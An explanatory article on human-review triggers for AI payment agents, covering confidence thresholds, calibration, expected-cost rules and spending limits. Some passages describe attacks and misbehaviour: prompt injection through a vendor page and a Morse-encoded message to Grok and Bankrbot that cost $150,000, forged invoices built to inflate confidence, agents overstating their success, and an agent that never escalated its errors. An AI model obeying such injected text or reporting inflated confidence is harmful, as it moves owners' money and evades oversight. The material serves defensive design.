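# Escalation triggers that ignore model confidence: monetary limits, unfamiliar situations and periods of heightened risk

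## Escalation, confidence and the cost of a mistake

An escalation trigger is a rule that stops an automated decision before it takes effect and passes it to a person, who can approve, change or refuse it. Businesses apply such rules to AI agents, programs that pay bills, issue refunds or book appointments with little supervision, because agents make mistakes and some do enough harm to justify a few minutes of human review. Many triggers pass a decision to a person when the model's estimate of its chance of being right falls below a threshold. Others ignore that estimate. A company may want a person to review every payment above €10,000, even when the model's estimate is 99.9%. It may also want a person to review requests unlike anything the system was built for, or ordinary requests during a wave of fraud.

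### What an agent does and what a person can stop

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model with tools, which are software connections that let its output change something in the world. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of trading, where a model can describe an investment strategy and an agent can execute the trades. An agent works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, according to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

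How often a person interrupts that loop depends on how the agent is configured. The same glossary treats frequent pauses for approval as the mark of low autonomy, and *How are AI agents used?* adds that an agent's tools do not determine how autonomous it is. Two firms can give the same agent the same access to a bank account, and one can let it pay freely while the other makes it wait for approval before every transfer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only agents that do most of their tasks alone, but under the standard it borrows, they are still expected to rely on their principal (the person or firm they work for) for critical determinations. Escalation rules specify which determinations count as critical.

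The running example is an invented agent that pays a company's supplier invoices, 10,000 a month. Of these, 9,000 are for €200, 900 are for €2,000 and 100 are for €20,000. At every size, one payment in a hundred is wrong (for example, a duplicate or a forged bill), and the company loses the full amount. Each human review costs €25 in staff time. Real firms recover some of the money they pay by mistake, but the example ignores this.

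If an agent escalates a €20,000 invoice that names a new bank account, the money isn't sent until a clerk has reviewed the invoice and decided whether to pay it. If the agent refuses to pay, the money isn't sent either, but nobody decides whether the supplier should have been paid. If it only warns the clerk, the transfer still goes ahead. An audit examines the transfer weeks later, which may improve the process but probably comes too late to recover the €20,000.

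Governance frameworks differ in how they group controls. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) classes mandatory escalation and blocking as "hard" controls. Its "soft" rules produce advisory or risk signals, which the system combines with other evidence before it acts or escalates. It lists the logging of human approvals and rejections separately, under auditability. Grouping escalation with blocking makes sense for security, since both stop the action, but it hides a difference in cost. Blocking takes no reviewer time but loses every sound payment it stops, whereas escalation saves those payments at €25 each.

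### Where a confidence number comes from

Under confidence-based routing, a system acts when its estimated chance of being right is above a set threshold and escalates the case otherwise. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe drugs, describes a medical version in which the agent halts and routes the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a defined threshold. That threshold is a policy choice that someone must be responsible for. The paper's questionnaire lists the AI company, a regulator, the hospital and the reviewing clinician among the options for who should set it.

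The number to hold against the bar can come from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each as it goes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a common formula, the geometric mean over an answer of m tokens:

confidence = exp[ (1/m) × (ln ℓ₁ + ln ℓ₂ + … + ln ℓₘ) ]

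Here ℓᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about 0.71. However, the formula measures how predictable the wording was, so two ways of stating the same decision, such as "Pay on 1 March" and "pay on March 1st", split the probability between them. Vendors of closed models may also withhold the token probabilities (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

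A developer can also show the model the question and its own answer, and prompt it for the probability that the answer is correct. This works with any model and takes very little compute, but the probability is itself generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's actual accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models tend to give probabilities near the maximum whether their answers are right or wrong.

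A developer can estimate confidence from how often a model's answers agree, without asking the model to rate its own confidence. The developer runs the same question several times and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. If eight out of ten runs match an invoice to the same purchase order, the confidence is 0.8. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. The method also assigns a confidence of 1 to a wrong answer if the model misreads a smudged figure the same way every time.

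The remaining option is a separate, much smaller model that predicts whether an answer is right from the first model's internal activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports probes scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated percentages did little better than chance. The score is the probability that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes provide a real signal, but a weak one for decisions about moving money, and developers need access to the model's internals and a set of answers with known outcomes to build them.

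No method of estimating a model's confidence has proved best. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods on medical consultations. Ten used token probabilities, 13 used agreement and four used stated confidence.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the invoices to which it gives 90% confidence, nine in ten are right. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so no single payment can show that a 90% confidence was wrong. In the example, 99% of the invoices are right, so an agent that gave every invoice 99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help in choosing which to review.

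A score can also sort cases well without being a true probability. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* describes a system that uses the model's self-reported uncertainty to send doubtful credit applications to human review. The paper's stated goal is control, and it explicitly makes no claim of calibration. On 300 synthetic applications, altered in four ways to test stability, outcomes flipped 69% less often than with heuristic baselines at comparable review rates. A company can use such a score to decide which cases to review first, but it needs a probability to decide whether a given case is worth spending €25 to review.

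Confidence is harder to judge for agents because they take many steps and the company cares about the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the goal as measuring joint uncertainty over the full sequence of actions, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that methods built for single outputs miss how uncertainty compounds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibrating every step does not guarantee calibration over the run. Suppose the invoice agent reads the bill, matches it to an order, checks the bank details and enters the payment, with a 99% chance of getting each step right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Developers have summarised a run's confidence using either the product of its step probabilities, which is 96% here, or the lowest one, which is 99%. A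 98% threshold would therefore block the payment if the company used the product, but not if it used the lowest probability.

### The expected-cost rule

Where should the bar stand? Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the loss if it acts and is wrong, and c the cost of a review. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Escalating costs c in any event. So it pays to escalate when

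(1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, for a calibrated agent, 1 − c/L is the only confidence threshold that minimises expected cost. At that threshold, acting and escalating have the same expected cost. With a lower threshold, the system acts on some cases where the expected loss exceeds the cost of a review. With a higher one, the company pays for reviews that are worth less than they cost. A constant bias in the confidence number has the same effect as moving the threshold. For example, a system that always overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points acts as though the threshold were five points lower.

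For the invoices the rule gives these figures:

| Invoice amount | Invoices a month | Wrong payments expected | Expected loss per unreviewed invoice | Confidence needed to pay without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 9,000 | 90 | €2 | 87.5% |
| €2,000 | 900 | 9 | €20 | 98.75% |
| €20,000 | 100 | 1 | €200 | 99.875% |

If the company knows only the general error rate, its best estimate of p is 99% for every invoice. That is well above the required confidence at €200, just above it at €2,000 and below it at €20,000. Without case-by-case confidence, the rule therefore depends only on the amount. The break-even amount, at which the expected loss equals the cost of a review, is a starting point for setting a monetary limit.

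The idea is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read magnetic ink characters on cheques and other business documents. His paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), lets the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Chow assigned the highest loss to a misreading, a lower one to a rejection and the lowest to a correct reading, and said the losses could be actual dollars. Losses could also differ between misreadings, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than mistaking it for a nine. The best machine computes the expected loss of each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the smallest.

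A second paper by Chow, published in the same volume in 1970, reduces this to one threshold when all errors cost the same. The machine rejects a character, for rescanning or manual inspection, when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t. Chow called t the normalised cost of rejection. It is the extra cost of a reject over a correct reading, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct reading. If correct readings cost nothing, t is c/L, which gives the rule above.

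Chow also worked out how many errors rejection prevents. Some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly, so rejecting one more usually prevents less than one error. At threshold t, each further rejection prevents only t errors on average. For a €200 invoice t is 0.125, so at the margin eight more reviews prevent one error, and €200 of staff time saves €200. For a €20,000 invoice, preventing one more error takes 800 reviews at the margin.

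Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, as c/L does across the invoices. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule does not need an exact probability. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The estimate only has to be on the correct side of the threshold, so its accuracy matters most near 0.8.

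Two optimistic assumptions remain. The first is that review works. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's own preference as the truth, so in their model a reviewer cannot be wrong. If reviewers catch only a share q of the errors, the condition for escalating becomes (1 − p) × q × L > c, and fewer cases meet it. The second assumption is that somebody knows c and L and has set the escalation threshold accordingly. A model that decides for itself when to escalate applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, tasks such as loan approval along with a figure for how accurate a prediction would be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half its cases. The estimates ranged from 53% to more than 100%, the latter meaning that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction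 were certain to be right. None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the baseline prompts specified no costs, but neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

### Triggers that ignore confidence

A context-independent trigger is a rule that escalates a case whatever confidence the model reports. A trigger qualifies if the outcome for a given case, such as the same invoice from the same supplier on the same day, cannot change when only the model's confidence varies from zero to certainty.

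The rule "a person signs every payment above €10,000" applies whatever the model's confidence. The expected-cost rule takes the amount into account but still depends on confidence, so a €20,000 invoice goes out unreviewed once the model's confidence reaches 99.9%. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) defines decision risk as impact × (1 − confidence) and requires escalation when that risk exceeds a maximum. At a confidence of 1 the risk is zero, however grave the impact, so this rule also depends on confidence. The framework has a separate ceiling on impact, above which the system may not automate a decision at any confidence.

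The name "context-independent" is imprecise, because these triggers may depend on the amount, the novelty of a case or the date, all of which are context in the ordinary sense. They are independent only of the model's confidence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists uncertainty thresholds, novelty conditions, stake-related flags and signs of drift together as escalation triggers. The test separates the uncertainty thresholds from any of the others that do not use the confidence number.

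A monetary limit is the amount, for a single payment or a running total, above which the agent may not act alone. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar rule, in which large transactions automatically trigger human review while high-volume, low-risk work runs unattended.

A novelty trigger escalates out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those the system was trained or tested on. The trigger is independent of the model's confidence only if it measures unfamiliarity without using that confidence.

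Tightening a threshold sends more cases to a human when risk rises, for instance during a wave of fraud. A lower monetary limit applies regardless of the model's confidence, but a higher confidence threshold still lets a case through if the model is confident enough, so only the decision to raise that threshold is independent of the model.

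## Why some rules ignore the model's confidence

The expected-cost rule already accounts for the amount of a payment, so a separate limit that ignores confidence needs its own justification. The usual argument is that models' confidence is often wrong, and that a forged document or a misleading instruction can both cause an error and raise the model's confidence. On a large payment, even a small error in the confidence can lead to the wrong decision. Like the case for any escalation rule, the argument also depends on human reviewers catching enough mistakes to be worth their cost.

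### How often confidence is wrong

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared agents' estimates of success with their results on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. Three models each wrote a patch for every task. A second agent built on the same model then inspected the patched code and estimated the chance that it was correct. This second agent had read-only access, so it could not see the test results.

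| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success rate | Chance that a working patch got a higher estimate than a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The errors also leaned towards overconfidence. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Overconfidence is the more expensive error for an escalation rule, because an overconfident invoice agent sends money it should have held for review, while an underconfident one only costs the company an unnecessary €25 review.

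Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are dated, but overconfidence still appears in later work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods that prompt an agent for its confidence, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate with all three methods. The paper attributes this to the prompting itself, since an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it.

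The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall with 3,000 open questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model may decline to answer any of them. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates at the start of November 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Cohere's Command A+.

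These rates apply only to the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 14% means five or six wrong answers, and a rate of 4% means one or two. The test measures whether a model holds back when it lacks the answer, which a company depends on when it lets an agent decide what to escalate. It doesn't measure calibration directly, because it doesn't collect confidence percentages. The rate differs even among the three models with the lowest figures, so a company that switches models could see more errors go unescalated even if its rules stay the same.

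Better training can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that attempts each task several times in a simulated household. At every step, the agent states how confident it is that the attempt will succeed, and training rewards it according to how well that probability matches the outcome. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when cases are grouped by stated confidence, so 0.12 is a gap of 12 percentage points.

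An easier correction is to adjust the model's confidence estimates afterwards, without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues used a method called Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. It could not improve the ranking in the table, because the curve keeps the estimates in the same order. When working patches get higher estimates than faulty ones only 58% of the time, an accurate curve has to move most estimates close to the average success rate, which is little help in finding the faulty patches.

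How well confidence ranks cases seems to depend on the task and the training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes the scores as useful for ranking, but not as probabilities until they are recalibrated. In the simulated household, the agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it would fail, but was worse at separating failed from successful attempts at the same task. An invoice agent with the same pattern might be less confident about handwritten bills in general without being able to identify the one it has misread.

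### Errors that raise confidence

Suppose a fraudster forges an invoice that copies a real supplier's layout, cites a real purchase order and asks for the exact amount outstanding. Each correct detail makes the agent more likely to pay and more confident in doing so. The fraudster might also add a line claiming that the finance director has approved a new bank account, which would have the same effect if the agent believed it.

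Good calibration in the past does not protect the company from forgeries designed to earn high confidence. Suppose the agent assigns 99.9% confidence to 1,000 invoices and is wrong about one, which is perfect calibration. A fraudster then works out what such invoices look like and sends ten forgeries, which the agent accepts with the same confidence. It is now wrong about 11 of 1,010 invoices, so its accuracy has fallen to 98.9% while its confidence is still 99.9%. Calibration depends on both the model and who sends it invoices, so it can get worse even when the model stays the same.

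Something similar can happen without any fraud. Kaddour and colleagues describe a programming task in which the agent had to add a display setting to a web browser. Before any work began, the model put the chance of success at 45%, because it might not know the exact name of a setting that the solution needed. After it saw a tidy, plausible patch, its estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before they saw a patch than afterwards, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

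A second opinion from another model may not help much, because a plausible document can mislead both. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident whether they were judging their own patches or another model's, so a check by a different vendor's model won't fix the problem alone.

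Asking a reviewing agent to look for faults can reduce its overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to search for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. The share of failed patches that it rated at 70% or above fell from 72% to 45%. In an ordinary review, the agent gave one single-line fix 85%. When told to look for bugs, it gave the same fix 25% because it found that another function would still omit the new field. The bug search raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still very little compared with €25 for a human review.

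The improvement was uneven across models. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, 11 and 12 points, so the new instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Gemini's fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two found real faults. With 100 tasks, neither result is statistically firm.

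Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, recommend a kill-switch triggered by signals inside the model instead of the confidence it reports. This avoids some of the problems with self-reported percentages, but the signals still come from a network that has read the forged invoice, and a good forgery may affect them too. A monetary limit depends only on the amount, which the wording of the invoice cannot change, but a fraudster who knows the limit can ask for less.

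### Large payments leave little room for error

If the agent's stated confidence is too high by δ, the company underestimates its expected loss by δ × L, where L is the amount at stake. For a €20,000 invoice, 99.9% confidence implies an expected loss of €20, so the company should pay without a €25 review. But if the true error rate is 1%, just 0.9 percentage points higher, the expected loss is €200 and the review is worthwhile. For a €200 invoice, the same difference raises the expected loss from €0.20 to €2, so the company should skip the review either way.

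Measured calibration errors are large by this standard. For a €20,000 invoice, the expected-cost rule requires 99.875% confidence, which allows an error rate of at most 0.125%. A gap of 12 percentage points, the upper end of what the household agent achieved after training, is nearly a hundred times larger. Even the one-point gap left after the correction to GPT-5.2-Codex would mean an expected loss of €200 per invoice. Neither gap was measured on invoice payments, and an agent that is right 99% of the time will probably have smaller gaps, but the company still has to show that they are small enough.

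The company can do this by checking invoices that the agent was nearly certain about. If it checks n of them and finds no errors, the usual 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. Skipping the review is justified only if this limit is at most c/L, where c is the cost of a review, so the company needs about 3 × L/c error-free checks. That number grows with the size of the payment, and the company has fewer large payments to check than small ones.

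| Invoice amount | Highest error rate at which skipping review pays | Error-free checks needed | Time to receive that many invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 12.5% | 24 | Under a day |
| €2,000 | 1.25% | 240 | About 8 days |
| €20,000 | 0.125% | 2,400 | 2 years |

The times apply to an agent that is nearly certain about every invoice. If it is less sure about some of them, the evidence takes longer to collect. A single error among the €20,000 invoices would raise the number of checks to about 3,800, which would take more than three years. During that time the company would be reviewing every large invoice anyway, as a monetary limit would have required.

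Conditions also have to stay the same while the evidence builds up. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose returns change after a vendor updates the language model it relies on, without setting off any of the fund's alerts. An update to the invoice agent would likewise weaken the evidence from earlier checks. They also point out that fixed trading rules restrict what a system may do but don't show whether its behaviour has drifted. Similarly, a monetary limit protects the company from a bad €20,000 payment but doesn't show whether the agent has started making more mistakes on €200 ones.

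The company could collect evidence faster by pooling invoices of every size. It receives 10,000 a month, so 2,400 checks would take about a week and cost €60,000. Pooling works if small and large invoices have the same causes of error, as they might when the agent misreads a blurred scan. It works less well for fraud, because a forger has more reason to be careful with a €20,000 invoice than a €200 one. The pooled error rate would then understate the error rate for large invoices.

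### What a review has to catch

A review is worth its price if the reviewer catches a large enough share of the errors. With a true error rate of 1%, a €20,000 invoice has an expected loss of €200, so the €25 review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than one error in eight. Reviewing all 100 such invoices costs €2,500 a month, and a reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of €10,000 over the same period.

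Reviewers may not catch even the one in eight bad invoices needed to justify the expense, because people who see 99 sound invoices for every bad one may start approving them by habit. Reviewers also reject some good payments, and the resulting late fees and annoyed suppliers reduce the savings. At a true error rate of 0.1%, even a reviewer who caught every bad invoice wouldn't justify the expense, so this part of the argument depends on the error rate as much as on the reviewer.

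Reviewers can also catch only the errors that reach them. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an agent that investigates suspicious payments. A conventional classifier first gave each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1. Sharma selected 60 transactions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent, which used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction details, the classifier's score, the network of accounts involved and similar past cases. It then chose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

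The agent was right in 39 cases. The classifier alone, with any score of 0.5 or more counting as fraud, was right in 43. They disagreed in eight cases, and the agent was right in only two of those. These totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 37 | 2 |
| Agent wrong | 6 | 15 |

The agent never chose "escalate", even though it was wrong in more than a third of the cases. Sharma then tried a rule that escalated a case when the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It escalated two cases, and the agent had been wrong in both. The agent's other 19 errors passed without review and made up about a third of the 58 decisions that took effect automatically.

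Loosening the rule to escalate all eight disagreements would have caught six errors but missed 15, because in those cases the agent and the classifier made the same mistake. Their outputs were not independent, since the classifier's score was part of the agent's evidence. A company that escalates only when its models disagree will miss the errors they share.

One of the two escalated cases was a withdrawal of about 411,567 currency units, larger than roughly 94% of withdrawals in the data. It was fraudulent, but the agent concluded otherwise because the most similar past case was legitimate. The rule escalated it only because the classifier's score was 0.677, just over the 0.65 threshold. A monetary limit covering the largest tenth of withdrawals would have escalated it at any score, though one case is little evidence of how such a limit would have handled the agent's other 20 errors.

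The study is better evidence of what a narrow rule can miss than of whether review saves money. Sharma used synthetic transactions, designed the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, and did not involve human reviewers. Half of the 60 transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 0.18% of all the transactions that were difficult for the basic classifier. One automatic decision in three was wrong in the sample, so a perfect review costing €25 would pay for itself on any loss above about €76, but a bank with a much lower fraud rate could not use that figure.

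### When confidence is enough

The main objection to a separate limit is that it does the same job as the expected-cost rule, but less well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the threshold 1 − c/L already gives the lowest expected cost if the agent is calibrated. Any further rule can then only add reviews that cost more than they save. Suppose the invoice agent reports 99.9% confidence for all 100 large invoices, and that figure is accurate. Reviewing them costs €2,500 a month and prevents at most €2,000 of expected losses, so the limit wastes at least €500.

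A simulation by Sarker compared two ways of choosing which of 10,000 invented decisions to automate, and repeated the comparison 200 times. The first method used only the model's confidence. The second also considered the quality of the supporting evidence, whether it applied in the right jurisdiction and how serious a mistake would be, with a ceiling on seriousness. Both methods automated about 44% of decisions. The error rate among automated decisions was 12.3% with the first method and 8.8% with the second, and high-impact errors fell from 11.9 to 2.5 per 1,000.

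However, the simulation used the same evidence and jurisdiction variables to set each decision's probability of error, so the second method could calculate that probability exactly and the first could not. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the ceiling and how much from the better probability. Someone who prefers the expected-cost rule could cite them as a reason to improve the confidence number and drop the ceiling.

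A better reply comes from robust decision-making, a group of methods for choosing when the probabilities are themselves in doubt. In one common version, the company considers a range of plausible error rates and makes the choice that does best if the worst of them is true. Let e be the worst plausible error rate. It replaces the agent's own estimate in the earlier condition for escalating, where q is the share of errors that reviewers catch:

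e × q × L > c.

The agent's confidence no longer appears in the calculation. If e is 1% and reviewers catch every error, the company should escalate every payment above €2,500, whatever confidence the agent reports. This monetary limit has the same effect as capping the agent's confidence at 99%. Below €2,500, the company can still use the agent's confidence to escalate invoices that look doubtful.

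The result depends heavily on the worst error rate the company considers plausible. If that rate is above 12.5%, the company would have to review even its €200 invoices. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost €250,000 a month, more than four times the €56,000 it would expect to lose by reviewing none. The company therefore has to base the worst plausible rate on evidence. For instance, if 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit is about 1%.

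A moderately sceptical company can justify the limit without planning for the worst case. Suppose it thinks the true error rate on its large invoices is either 0.1%, as the agent reports, or 1%. If the agent is right, reviewing all 100 invoices costs €500 a month more than it saves. If the rate is 1%, a perfect reviewer saves €17,500 a month after costs. The reviews are therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of the higher rate is more than about 3%, which is a modest level of doubt given how far agents' confidence has differed from their accuracy in tests. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the chance would have to be more than about 17%, so the case for the limit is weaker.

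The objection is strong where the company has enough recent checks to trust the confidence number and nobody has much to gain by deceiving the agent. This is probably true of the €200 invoices, since a few dozen checks are enough and a new batch arrives every day. The objection also applies when the limit is too low. If the company reviewed every payment above €1,000, it would spend €22,500 a month reviewing the €2,000 invoices to prevent at most €18,000 of losses. The objection is much weaker for the €20,000 invoices, because there are only 100 a month and they are the most worth forging.

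## Limits on money: single payments, running totals and splitting

The simplest trigger that ignores confidence is a limit on how much an agent may pay without review. The expected-cost rule can help a company set this limit. A limit can also cap the company's losses when nobody knows the agent's error rate, but only if it applies to the running total as well as to each payment. Otherwise, anyone who knows the limit can get around it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

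### The break-even amount

Under the expected-cost rule, a review is worthwhile when the error rate e times the amount of the payment is greater than the review cost c. The two are equal at the break-even amount:

break-even amount = c / e

If a review costs €25, the break-even amount is €2,500 at a 1% error rate and €500 at a 5% error rate.

This formula assumes that reviewers catch every error and that the company never recovers money it pays by mistake. If reviewers catch a share q of errors and the company recovers a share r of that money, the break-even amount becomes c / (e × q × (1 − r)).

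| Error rate | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch half, company recovers 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | €12,500 | €25,000 | €41,667 |
| 1% | €2,500 | €5,000 | €8,333 |
| 5% | €500 | €1,000 | €1,667 |

A review that misses half the errors still costs €25 but prevents only half the loss, so it makes sense only on larger payments. Worse reviewers therefore justify a higher limit, though the company might do better to train them than to raise it.

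Small mistakes in setting the limit cost little. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing a €2,000 invoice wastes €5 on average, and failing to review a €3,000 one loses the same amount. In the running example, any limit from €2,000 to just under €20,000 escalates the same 100 invoices. A large mistake costs more. If the true error rate is 5% and the company keeps the limit at €2,500, it skips 900 reviews a month that would each save €75 on average, for a total loss of €67,500 a month.

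### What a limit guarantees

The break-even amount is only as accurate as the estimated error rate, but a limit also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on that estimate. If the payment system enforces a limit of €2,500, no single unreviewed payment can lose more than that, whether the agent misreads a bill or accepts a forged one.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two losses that such a limit would have reduced. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its roughly 52 million crypto tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. In the other case, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse code message and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot then sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A $1,000 limit would have stopped both transfers,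 even though the first was apparently a mistake and the second an attack.

A limit on single payments does not cap the total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to INR 50,000 per order. The agent follows an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page to ignore a rival's quotes, then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order is for the full INR 50,000, the company spends INR 2 million and overpays by about INR 333,000 without exceeding the per-order limit. A monthly cap of INR 500,000 would have escalated the eleventh order.

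If an agent can make at most N unreviewed payments in a period, each of at most M and together totalling at most T, the most it can lose without review in that period is the smaller of N × M and T. With neither N nor T, the possible loss is unlimited, because the agent can always make another payment.

The guarantee is weaker for a company that pays a lot of bills. With a €2,500 limit, the invoice agent normally pays 9,000 invoices of €200 and 900 of €2,000 a month without review. These total €3.6 million, so a monthly cap below that would stop ordinary work. A daily cap helps more. Ordinary payments average €180,000 a day over 20 working days, so a daily cap of €250,000 would leave room for busy days and limit the damage before someone notices a problem.

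The company also has to define the period. If the cap covers a calendar month, the agent can spend the full amount on 31 January and again on 1 February. A cap on any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

### Limits on the number of payments and on who receives them

A cap on the number of payments can stop some losses that a cap on the amount allows. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each payout, in case a recipient changes at the last minute, and allows at most one such change. A limit on the total amount sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12 units so that the agent can redirect the largest payout. But that limit would also let the agent redirect all three 4-unit payouts, which a limit of one change would prevent.

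Suppose the payer decides to redirect the 12-unit payout, but an attacker controls the agent and the payment system cannot yet verify this decision. The attacker can send the 12 units to the old recipient and redirect the three small payouts, which also total 12, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the system instead allows one redirected payment of any size, the attacker can redirect only one small payout, and the worst loss falls to 16 units.

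The benefit depends on how much the amounts vary, and there is none if they are all equal. In tests with 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change recipient, the count reduced the worst loss by about 16–17% on one set of amounts and 10–13% on another. In a third test, on 760 cases that each allowed one change, the reduction was under 3%.

A company can also set limits by payee. The invoice agent might pay established suppliers up to €2,500 without review but escalate the first payment to any new supplier or bank account. Companies often combine several kinds of limit. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa's planned payment feature for ChatGPT would include spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants.

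### Two deployed systems

Circle issues the digital dollar USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. Its wallets for AI agents limit how much of these currencies an agent can transfer. Customers who set their own limits must cap transfers per transaction, day, week and month, and no cap may be larger than the one for the next longer period. Without custom limits, a wallet can send up to 100 USDC a month. Customers can also list approved or blocked recipients.

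Suppose a customer sets caps of 50, 100, 300 and 600 USDC. On its own, the daily cap of 100 USDC would allow 3,000 USDC in 30 days, so the monthly cap of 600 USDC reduces the worst loss to a fifth of that. Because of the daily cap, a faulty agent would need at least six days to spend the full 600 USDC, which gives the customer time to notice.

Circle's wallets block a payment that exceeds a cap instead of escalating it to a person. A customer who wants the payment to go through has to change the limit or pay another way. Blocking may be enough for a hobbyist with 100 USDC at stake, but a company with a genuine €20,000 bill needs someone to approve it.

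*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a design that does escalate. In its example, an agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and pays a routine $3,800 invoice without review. When it proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, two people have to approve exactly the same transaction. The system then checks the rules again and may authorise that one payment without changing the agent's limits. The design also reserves money for pending payments. Otherwise, if the agent had $1,000 left and requested two $800 payments at the same moment, the system might approve both.

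The insurer Allianz uses a monetary ceiling to determine which claims its AI agents prepare. Its Project Nemo, which began in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils during power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents process claims under AUD 500. They check the customer's coverage, whether there was a storm and whether there are signs of fraud, then work out the payout and write a summary. A human makes the payment decision on every claim, even one for AUD 250, so the ceiling doesn't give the agents authority to pay.

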